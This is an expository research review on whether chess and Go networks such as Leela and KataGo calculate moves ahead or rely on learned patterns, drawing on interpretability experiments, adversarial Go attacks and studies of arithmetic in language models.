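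The corrupted position must not differ too much from the original, or almost every part of the network will seem important. Jenner and colleagues wanted small alterations that refute the winning move for a reason that shallow heuristics would miss. For each puzzle they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it brought Leela's probability for the winning move below 10 per cent while barely lowering the weak network's score for that move. They also removed candidates that made the position clearly better for the solver, since these often create a more attractive move elsewhere. Of the rest, they picked the alteration that changed the weak network's output least. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle the altered square was h6, which is on the line along which the rook gives checkmate.

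They measured the damage in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. In the early layers the altered square matters most, because nothing else in the input has changed. In the last layers the landing square of the first move matters most, because the network computes the move's score from it. Neither effect is evidence of look-ahead. In the middle layers, however, the square where the third move will land matters most. Patching it after layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

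For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most damaging square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Their average effect was 0.55, which would take 50 per cent down to about 37. This is a demanding comparison because it picks the worst of 61 squares after the fact, yet the third move's square still does more than three times as much damage. That difference is hard to explain by the square happening to be in a busy part of the board.

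The second move's landing square has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's. This fits poorly with the idea that the network plays through the line in order, since the opponent's reply makes the third move possible. Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations but did not test them. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or the patch may do little harm because removing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse.

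### Heads that link the moves

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, information has to travel between the two moves' squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

An attention head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, that set how much information flows from one square to the other. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to about 18 per cent or lower. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million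 attention weights, so such a large effect from one of them is strong evidence that the connection matters in these puzzles.

In the 17 per cent of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, however, removing the single weight did less damage than removing the other 4,095. Most of the other effects were also weaker in these puzzles, although they followed the same pattern. The evidence about L12H12 therefore mainly concerns sacrifices and similar exchanges, and the head may do something different in other positions.

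Other heads link squares according to how the pieces move. Jenner and colleagues inspected examples and found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. Such heads are unsurprising, since the network receives information about which squares any piece could reach from each square. The question is whether the network uses them for moves not yet played. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, the network would have to work out what the rook, which is still on d4, would attack from h4.

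To test this, they blocked the flow of information out of the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes that move. They left open the connection between the piece's current square and its landing square, so the network could still represent the move and would lose only its consequences. They used puzzles whose best line goes beyond three moves, so the third move had consequences to work out. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, made little difference. Of all the experiments, this one seems to come closest to showing a calculation, because the damage depends on how the piece could move from a square it has not yet reached.

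Some puzzles show no effect even after the filtering. Jenner told Filan that he and his colleagues had examined some of these by hand and could usually find a reason, but conceded that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

### Reading the third move from the network

Patching shows that a square matters, but it does not show what information is there. For that, researchers use a probe, a small model that they train to predict something, in this case a later move, from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues gave their probe the landing square of the first move, which anyone can read from Leela's output, and trained it to pick out the landing square of the third. It scores each square y by

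hᵧᵀ Uᵀ V h₁

where hᵧ and h₁ are the lists of 768 numbers on square y and on the first move's landing square, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. L12H12 computes its weights with a formula of the same form. They trained the probe on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

After layer 12, the probe predicted the right square 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters was right 15 per cent of the time, so the first probe was not just solving the puzzles itself. The 92 per cent figure is partly due to the filter, which had removed puzzles whose third move was hard to predict.

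A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Jenner told Filan that he would worry about drawing conclusions about the mechanism from the probe alone. Removing the direction the probe found often damaged Leela's play, but so did other changes of similar size, and he had no result in which adding such a direction made Leela choose a different move. The probe shows that Leela represents the third move, while the evidence that it uses the move comes from the patching and the attention heads. Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three kinds of test on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though one of its intermediate layers had the right move. They found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects from the interventions.

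### Longer lines

In a 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The study is often summarised as showing look-ahead of seven moves, a count that includes the move the network is about to make and the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares where the pieces land, giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice belongs to set 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. A puzzle whose three moves land on different squares belongs to set 123. He used the earlier study's puzzles for the five-move lines. For the seven-move lines, he assembled about 2,200 more with a looser filter, which let the weak network give the first move a probability of up to 20 per cent.

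How much a later move mattered depended heavily on how its square related to those of the two moves before it.

| Last three moves of the line | Five-move set | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the solver plays elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| The opponent moves and the solver captures that piece | 11233 | Weak |

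The same order held for the third move, and roughly for the seventh. L12H12 also carried information from the fifth move's square to the first's in sets 11223 and 11234, and a small amount from the seventh in some longer lines. Cruz concludes that the network handles the third, fifth and seventh moves with similar mechanisms, which respond to a relation between successive moves wherever it occurs in the line. This supports the look-ahead view, because separate associations for each depth would not be expected to share mechanisms. However, L12H12 did not behave as predicted in sets 12334 and 12344.

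The signal also weakens for later moves. For the seventh move, the probe did only slightly better than it did on a random network, and patching had a small effect, so the network probably doesn't look much further ahead. Patching the squares of the opponent's moves again had no significant direct effect, but a probe could identify those squares with high accuracy. The network therefore represents the opponent's replies, which makes the missing effect in the earlier study less of a problem for the look-ahead account, although it is still unclear how the network uses the replies.

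Different heads matter in different kinds of position. L12H12 has its largest effect in set 112, particularly when the line ends in checkmate. L12H17, also in layer 12, matters more in some five-move lines without checkmate. In the three-move sets 122 and 123, patching any single head had little effect. If Leela looks ahead, it seems to use several specialised mechanisms, which fits poorly with the compression argument's prediction of one general procedure.

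### Several lines at once

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line per puzzle. To test whether Leela also weighs alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles with two competing lines, one of which was the correct solution. Leela had to assign a probability of at least 30 per cent to each line's first move, and then at least 70 per cent to its expected second and third moves. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, and Cruz excluded solutions ending in checkmate. Of just over four million puzzles, 609 qualified. The corrupted positions had to make both first moves worse.

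Patching the landing square of B's first move raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. This is nearly automatic, because Leela computes the score of B's first move from that square and the probabilities of all moves must add up to one. Patching the landing square of B's third move is more informative. It often raised the odds of A's first move too, which suggests that the network represents the continuations of both lines and that each continuation supports its own first move. The effects were smaller than in the single-line puzzles, and each of the four sets that Cruz presents had only 36 to 111 puzzles. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, the two first moves also had noticeably different probabilities before patching.

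Attention head L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with little flow between the lines. So the network may evaluate the lines separately and compare them only in the final step, which turns scores into probabilities. Whether this counts as internal search depends on how much comparison the definition requires. This process is much simpler than the search that produced the training data, where a bad result in one line sends later simulations into another.

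Jenner described a more direct test to Filan. He and his colleagues took positions in which either of two first moves began a checkmating sequence, and they measured the network's evaluation of the position instead of its move probabilities. The evaluation stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined, as it should if the network treats either mate as sufficient. The requirement that move probabilities add up to one cannot explain this result. But they tried the test on only a few positions and never published it, because they had no reliable way to find many suitable puzzles.

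In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so people can often tell what each one responds to. For example, one feature responds to squares a bishop can reach, and another to pieces a pawn can capture. By suppressing features one at a time, they traced which ones contributed to each candidate move and found that the pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel.

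In one of their positions, White can checkmate immediately by taking on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8 per cent, behind a pawn capture with 35.8 per cent and just ahead of another queen capture with 26.1. The pathway for the mating move included features for the supporting bishop on d3 and for the black rook's defence. Lin and colleagues attribute the network's failure to rank the mate first to features that gave too much weight to defensive needs around White's pawn on g2. The result agrees with Cruz's account, in which the network processes candidate moves in parallel. But Lin and colleagues point out that the policy head scores each move from its own two squares, so the parallel pathways may reflect the architecture more than a learned search. The features in this example also represent attacks and defences on the current board, not a sequence of future moves.

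### The missing algorithm

Brinkmann and colleagues could say what each layer of the tree-climbing transformer computes, but nobody can yet do this for Leela. Jenner told Filan that the results fit at least two procedures. The network might start from a desirable later move, such as a checkmate, and find a first move that prepares it. Or it might take each candidate first move, work out a good follow-up and use this to judge the candidate. Both procedures would make the third move's square important and would send information from that square to the first move's square.

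A sufficiently detailed multi-move pattern might need some of the same information as look-ahead, such as whether anything can block the rook on h4. Cruz accepts that his experiments cannot determine whether the network's behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching". The evidence that look-ahead explains best is the network's reuse of the same components. It applies piece-movement heads to squares the pieces have not reached, and it uses L12H12 for moves at several depths. For future work, Cruz proposes testing whether these mechanisms still work in positions unlike the training data or under slightly different rules of chess.

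## The case that imitation produces stored patterns

Some critics accept the measurements on Leela but doubt that they show look-ahead. The pseudonymous author p.b., who writes on the forum LessWrong, has developed this view most fully and thinks Leela has learned a very large number of multi-move patterns. In comments on the post announcing Jenner and colleagues' results, p.b. argued that patching experiments cannot distinguish such patterns from look-ahead, even in principle.

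A network that had learned the knight sacrifice on g6 as a pattern would at first play it in some positions where it fails, then gradually learn the exceptions. For example, it fails when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4, where the rook has to give mate. Once the pattern includes a condition about h4, replacing the activations on that square would damage the network's choice of move even if the network never calculated the line of play.

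On this view, an ability based on search would generalise better than one based on stored patterns. Suppose no piece ever blocked this particular mate in the training games. A network that played through the moves would still find the block, because it could apply what it had learned elsewhere about bishops and checks, while a network with only the pattern would sacrifice the knight even though the mate no longer worked. Almost every deep combination is new, so p.b. thinks no stock of patterns could cover them. Human players use both methods. In a fast game p.b. would play this sacrifice instantly, but calculating an unfamiliar line takes deliberate effort.

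Jenner replied that he saw no sharp boundary. A network could learn the sacrifice for these exact squares, or learn a version that also covers the mirror image. It could also learn that the pawn on h7 does not really protect g6, which would apply to captures there by other pieces. Each version is more general than the last, and he placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because some of its attention heads are used in many kinds of position. p.b. answered that the argument does not require a sharp boundary, only some mechanisms that are clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the same patching results. This seems right about patching a single square but less convincing about the shared piece-movement heads.

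### A test on composed problems

In 2024, p.b. tested the pattern account by comparing Leela's choice of move with its value output. If the network chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, its value output should also show that White is winning. If the network has only recognised a promising kind of move, the value output might stay low.

The test used chess compositions, which are positions invented as puzzles. They tend to look unlike positions from games, and composers try to make the solution hard to guess. p.b. took 193,704 of them from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, and had 54,424 left after removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with the chess engine Stockfish. In many of these, White was winning easily and the difficulty was finding the fastest mate, which Leela's training does not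 reward. p.b. then kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela's policy output ranked the right first move highest in a little over half of the problems. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so this is far better than guessing. But three other results did not look like calculation:

- The network solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones. For people and search programs, longer mates are generally harder.
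- Its predicted winning chance averaged about 40 per cent on the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and about 30 per cent on those it missed. A player who had found a forced mate would be nearly certain of winning.
- Even on solved problems, the predicted chance fell as White's material got worse, and it dropped to about zero when White was far behind.

The result on depth is the weakest of these. As p.b. points out, composers of short problems have fewer moves in which to surprise the solver, so they probably put more of the surprise into the first move. Short and long problems so differ in how natural the first move looks as well as in how far a solver must calculate. The result on material is stronger. If the network had followed the line to mate, being behind in material should hardly have affected its evaluation. Some look-ahead may still reach the policy output without reaching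 the value output, or it may cover the first few moves and stop short of the mate.

Jenner replied that these problems are so hard that Leela often gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural even to a player who has not seen why it works. His own study had therefore filtered out puzzles that a weaker network could solve. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that if puzzles are selected because small networks are bad at them, it is no surprise that a bigger network is bad at them too.

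Both points are reasonable, since the two data sets were used to test different things. The composed problems test whether calculation explains most of Leela's success on difficult, artificial positions, and it probably does not. Jenner and his colleagues tested whether look-ahead occurs at all, in positions chosen to make it likely. The composed problems cannot rule out occasional look-ahead, and p.b. agreed that the results would fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead sometimes helps. A useful next step would be to check whether the predicted winning chance rises on problems that Leela solves and a weaker network misses.

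Jenner and p.b. also agree on more than their titles suggest. Jenner thinks it's quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and he expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He also noted that the mechanisms he found seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions. They still disagree about what a learned algorithm would look like. According to p.b., a network that learns to search should at some point start discarding stored knowledge it no longer needs, as networks trained on modular addition do. Jenner sees no such turning point between a look-up table and a pure tree search.

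### Ladders in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, the empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty, and the defender repeatedly extends the group to gain a second. The stones run diagonally until they reach the edge of the board, where the attacker captures the whole group. But if the defender already has a stone on the path, called a ladder breaker, the group can connect to it and escape.

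A ladder in Go is a good test of look-ahead because its result depends on moves far in the future, yet neither side has much choice along the way. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) studied ladders in Leela Zero, a Go program that copies AlphaGo Zero's design and training almost exactly. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether there was a ladder breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one (both figures come from averaging logarithms).

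She then used activation patching to insert activations from the boards with a breaker into runs on the matching boards without one. Leela Zero has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel is a grid of numbers covering the whole board. Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five layers produced 79.9 per cent of the effect of adding a breaker. The next most important channel produced 15.7 per cent.

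The early layers can do little to simulate a ladder. Leela Zero is a convolutional network, in which each point exchanges information only with its neighbours, so information can move at most two points per layer in each direction. In one of Du's examples, the breaker could not affect the ladder move until at least four layers had passed, and the network's evaluation was in place by about then. Channel 118 also behaved almost identically after she moved a stone to remove the ladder. The channel seems to respond to something like an obstruction along a diagonal, which later layers use if there is a ladder.

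Du concluded that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics and without internal search. She also found channels whose activations seemed to play out the ladder, but those channels had no causal role in the network's judgement.

The network judged ladders much less well when they were initially shorter or longer than the two lengths in Du's data. Du suspects that long ladders are rare in the training games because players hardly ever play them out. The drop in performance fits a learned shortcut better than a general procedure, which should work at any length. The network also uses separate channels for the four directions a ladder can run, but that is weaker evidence. Convolutional networks aren't built to treat the directions as equivalent, so a search might also need four copies.

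The experiment makes internal simulation unlikely for simple ladders of familiar lengths. It does not cover more complicated breakers, or fights in which each side has several plausible replies. It is also unclear how channel 118 forms, since the earlier components that Du identified account for only about 40 per cent of its effect.

### Rings of stones

A convincing failure on unfamiliar positions would support the pattern account more directly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports one, found by training a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game early. After the researchers added a rule against this, a new adversary learned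 to make KataGo form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured.

The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo's network without search. It won 97.3 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before it lost the ring.

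People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games. *Human games*, a page of records from the project, lists 14 wins in 15 games against a top KataGo bot and 6 wins in 9 against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). A convolutional network could count a group's liberties by passing messages from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one more liberty itself, it passes a count of four to the west. This works for a branching chain, but in a ring the messages can go round and count the same liberties again unless the network tracks which ones it has already counted. Wu guessed that fewer than one game in a thousand contains a large ring for which this matters, so training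 would hardly reward the extra computation. He was more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation was broadly right. As evidence, he pointed out that KataGo's evaluation usually becomes correct when someone edits the position to break the ring but keeps its other important features.

If Wu is right, the network fails because it has learned a fairly general procedure that gives wrong answers for a rare shape, not because it lacks a stored pattern. A comment under Du's post, apparently also by Wu, less generously describes what the network learned as "heuristics on top of heuristics", and cites large groups whose liberties Leela Zero miscounts.

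This failure is weak evidence against internal look-ahead. KataGo also lost when it ran an explicit search, presumably because the search relied on the network's mistaken evaluations to decide which lines to follow. A network that searched internally could fail for the same reason.

### What the Go programs learned from more examples

Attempts to repair the weakness give better evidence about how the networks generalise. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The new networks could soon beat the original adversary, and one of them won all 50 games against it with only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47 per cent of games against that same network, even when the network had 4,096 visits per move.

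Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. The researchers trained attackers separately for each defender, and ring attacks still worked against every defender.

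| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. A different attack on the nine-round network won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, the defenders mostly learned to resist the attacks they had trained against, and new attacks often needed only modest changes, such as a smaller group inside the ring or a longer ring. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these versions about equally easy to handle, but the networks' representations did not seem to carry over smoothly between them. p.b. would expect this sort of piecemeal learning. Scientific American quotes Wu as saying that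 strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

The transformer's losses also count against part of Wu's explanation, since they suggest the problem does not depend on a convolutional network passing messages between neighbours. His point about rare training examples could still hold. All these results concern whether a network can judge the safety of a group, so they do not show whether it represents future moves in familiar positions.

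### Arithmetic from many small rules

One objection to the pattern account is that a loose collection of rules seems too unreliable to give precise answers. Language models doing arithmetic are a relevant case, although they learned from text and not from the results of a search. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It used activation patching to find the components that matter, then examined individual neurons, which each produce one number within a layer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour.

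They could match 91 per cent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. To see how such rules could combine, suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third does the same for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first rule fits 31 answers, the first two together fit only 158, 168 and 178, and all three fit only 158, the correct answer. In the real model, many more neurons each add a little to the score, and no single neuron has to determine the answer.

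Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums to which it applied fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and by less on other sums. Switching off neurons linked to several of the rules for a given sum lowered accuracy much more. They also examined versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different stages of training. The rules built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method or that a general algorithm later replaced them.

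These results make it unlikely that the models mainly look up whole sums or carry digits as children learn to do. They also show that many partial rules can produce an exact answer, so a strong move from Leela need not come from a calculation. But researchers disagree about whether the rules amount to an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with a newer Llama. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models add two numbers with a form of the Clock algorithm, combining their positions to get the position of the answer.

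To test the representation, they replaced GPT-J's internal state for a number in one sum with the state their formula predicts for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the answer to the new sum by about 86 per cent as much as substituting the model's real state for that number did. The formula did less well on some other tasks, including integer division, so it may be incomplete.

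The two accounts may partly describe the same computation. A number's position on a circle where positions repeat every 10 gives its last digit, so a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could be responding to one part of that circle. Nikankin and colleagues would count that neuron as one rule among many, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would count it as a step in a single procedure.

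## Whether internal look-ahead decides the network's move

One contribution can favour the right answer and still be outweighed by the others when a network adds up many contributions to each score, as the arithmetic models seem to. The same could happen in Leela. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela's representations of future moves are crucial to its output in certain positions. This does not settle what happens when look-ahead conflicts with something else the network has learned. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues looked for such conflicts in the same network.

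### Reading a move from every layer

The policy head normally receives only the numbers from the last layer. But all the layers update the same lists of numbers, so researchers can also give the policy head the numbers from an earlier layer. This technique, called the logit lens, comes from work on language models. It requires an extra step for Leela, because each layer rescales the numbers after adding its own contribution, and the policy head works on numbers that have been through every rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the remaining layers with their contributions set to zero and their rescaling left in place. This gave them move probabilities for the input and for each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. The probabilities after layer 14 are the network's ordinary output.

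They then entered these sixteen policies and a reference Leela network in a tournament. Each pair played 400 games, and each policy always chose its most probable move.

| Policy read from | Tournament rating (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 3 | 832 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1,030 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
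| Full network | 2,268 |

The rating rises quickly, stays near 1,000 through the middle layers, and then gains more than 1,100 points in the last three layers. Bots that played these policies on Lichess showed much the same progression. The late rise begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. This timing is consistent with look-ahead adding to the network's strength, but those layers also do many other things.

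In individual positions the progress is much less steady. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early layers' ranking of the moves correlated negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stayed low until about layer 12. In one puzzle that the network solves, the winning knight check first ranks top at layer 6. A losing queen check ranks above it at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move ranks above it at layer 12, but the knight check finishes top with 88 per cent. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) reports that the early layers of another chess transformer correctly identify moves that its final layer ranks highly, so late reversals may not be typical of chess networks.

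The weakness of the middle layers may also be partly an effect of the method. A layer can hold useful information that the policy head cannot use until later layers have processed it. Other researchers address this by training a separate decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, but this would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find. The method Sandmann and colleagues used has no trained parts. Its main arbitrary choice, whether to keep certain constants in the skipped layers, changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

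### Forgotten puzzles

In one Lichess puzzle, Black wins by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The policy read from layer 7 gives this move a probability of 53 per cent. That rises to 88 per cent by layer 12, then falls to 31 per cent at layer 13 and 6 per cent in the final output, which gives more probability to bringing the queen back to c8 or d7. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when the right first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

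The dataset contains 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which an earlier layer solves but Leela's final output does not. They were selected with nearly the same filters that Jenner and colleagues used. Leela still had to give more than 50 per cent probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so it could play the rest of the combination if someone else started it. The same filters produced 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 88.6 per cent. The published figures imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles, while no layer solved the rest.

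In 98.3 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten solutions, the winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent of the 8,648.

The earlier look-ahead tests gave similar results here. In 85.9 per cent of the puzzles where the test was possible, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the right move further than 95 per cent of random-square patches did. In 61.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, removing the L12H12 weight that links the third move to the first did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Removing that weight in the queen puzzle cut the winning move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. Of the four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, two (L12H17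 and L13H3) behaved like L12H12 and the others had no visible effect.

These tests show that information about the third move still raises the score of the first, even though the first move loses. They do not show that look-ahead put the right move in first place in the earlier layer. To test whether it did, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which the patching test had found look-ahead and the right move was still in first place at layer 13. Removing the L12H12 weight displaced the right move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they removed all the head's other weights. Also removing the corresponding weight in L13H3 increased this to 44.4 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for a similar control. Information about later moves can also travel by other routes, so the true share may be higher.

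That leaves many forgotten puzzles in which the early solution may have had another source. In one of them, a rook sacrifice on g7 wins the queen, and the policy read from layer 0 already gives it 53 per cent. A head in layer 12 cannot have contributed to that, but a simple preference for captures that give check could have. The right move had more than a dozen layers in which it could rank first, and early layers favour aggressive moves, so in some of the 8,648 puzzles it presumably ranked first by chance before later layers demoted it. Only 43.7 per cent still had the right move ranked first at layer 13. The evidence supports Sandmann and colleagues' conclusion, that the network computes the correct solution and does not use it, for only some of the puzzles.

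### Caution in the last layers

Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe moves displaces the solutions. To measure such preferences they used Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine whose programmers wrote separate formulas for features such as king safety and threats. For a feature c and the move probabilities π read from a given layer, they computed

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

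where the sum runs over all legal moves m. Suppose, for example, that one move raises the safety of the player's own king by 20 points and the only other move lowers it by 30. A layer that gives them 40 and 60 per cent has a preference of −10 for king safety, and one that gives them 80 and 20 per cent has a preference of +10. Averaged over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

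To test whether this shift causes the misses, the researchers changed the preference directly. They calculated which small change to a layer's activations would most increase one of the full network's preferences, and averaged this over many positions and all 64 squares to get a single direction. They added a multiple of that direction to the activations on every square, a technique called steering. The best setting weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, using a change at layer 13 half as large as the typical activation there.

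With this setting, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the set used to choose the setting. On the broader set of 10,000, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The solve rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, the latter measured on puzzles not used to choose the steering strength. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

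Part of this gain probably comes from making the network more aggressive in general. The same setting solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no visible solution to recover. Nearly all forgotten puzzles reward forcing moves, so any change that makes the network more aggressive should help on them, whether or not it would help in an ordinary game. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety features were just labels for captures, checks and sacrifices. Features more closely tied to such moves steered somewhat better, but three of the four safety features worked better than their ties to these moves predicted.

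Another experiment gives more direct evidence of an override. Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles from the broader set. In these puzzles, the right move's probability was nearly the same through the intermediate layers with and without steering, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the final layer. If steering had worked mainly by producing better solutions, the gain should have appeared earlier.

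The final layer also adds about 600 Elo to the policy at layer 13, more than any other layer adds in the tournament. It corrects many more mistakes than it introduces, so the processing that discards these sacrifices is not simply a defect.

### The label that the search would have given

A network can miss a sacrifice because its teacher missed it too. If the network gives the winning move a low prior, the search might hardly explore it. The training label would then favour a quiet alternative, and a network that played the quiet move would be imitating its teacher correctly. Forgotten puzzles would then reflect a flaw in the training objective and provide little evidence about how well the network had learned from it.

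Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search on every puzzle, with the settings that had generated the network's training data. These included random noise at the root and a rule that stops the search when more visits barely change the distribution. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits on the forgotten puzzles. They compared the resulting visit-count target with the policies read from layer 13 and the final layer.

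| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of search visits on the right move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Puzzles where the search's top move is right | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Median probability of the right move, layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the right move, final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy loss, layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Cross-entropy loss, final layer | 2.22 | 0.52 |

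The search would almost always have produced the right label. This is the most informative result in the study because it locates the error in what the network learned. If a forgotten puzzle had come up in training, gradient descent would have strongly raised the score of the sacrifice. With a target of 93 per cent and an output of 16 per cent, the slope of the loss for that score is 0.16 − 0.93 = −0.77. Layer 13 was closer to the target than the final layer on 77.5 per cent of forgotten puzzles, but on only 7.3 per cent of solved ones. The high figure for forgotten puzzles partly follows from how they were chosen, since the final layer misses all of them by definition.

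The search succeeds because it evaluates positions that the policy has not yet reached. In the rook puzzle, the value head puts White's chance of winning at 20 per cent in the starting position, 99.5 per cent after the rook sacrifice, and 0.9 per cent after the king move that the policy ranks first. The training search tries every root move at least once, so it obtains these evaluations early and sends more visits to the sacrifice. Across the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move higher 97.0 per cent of the time. In most of the 49 puzzles where the search still chose wrongly, the value head rated the position after the winning move as lost.

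Even a small search often finds the right first move in forgotten puzzles. With the engine's default settings, it did so in 53.7 per cent of them with a limit of 8 nodes, 92.0 per cent with 128 and 99.1 per cent with 2,048. When the researchers replaced the final layer's policy with the layer-13 policy, the search solved 75.3 per cent with 8 nodes, so it needs more nodes to find these particular solutions when it uses the final layer.

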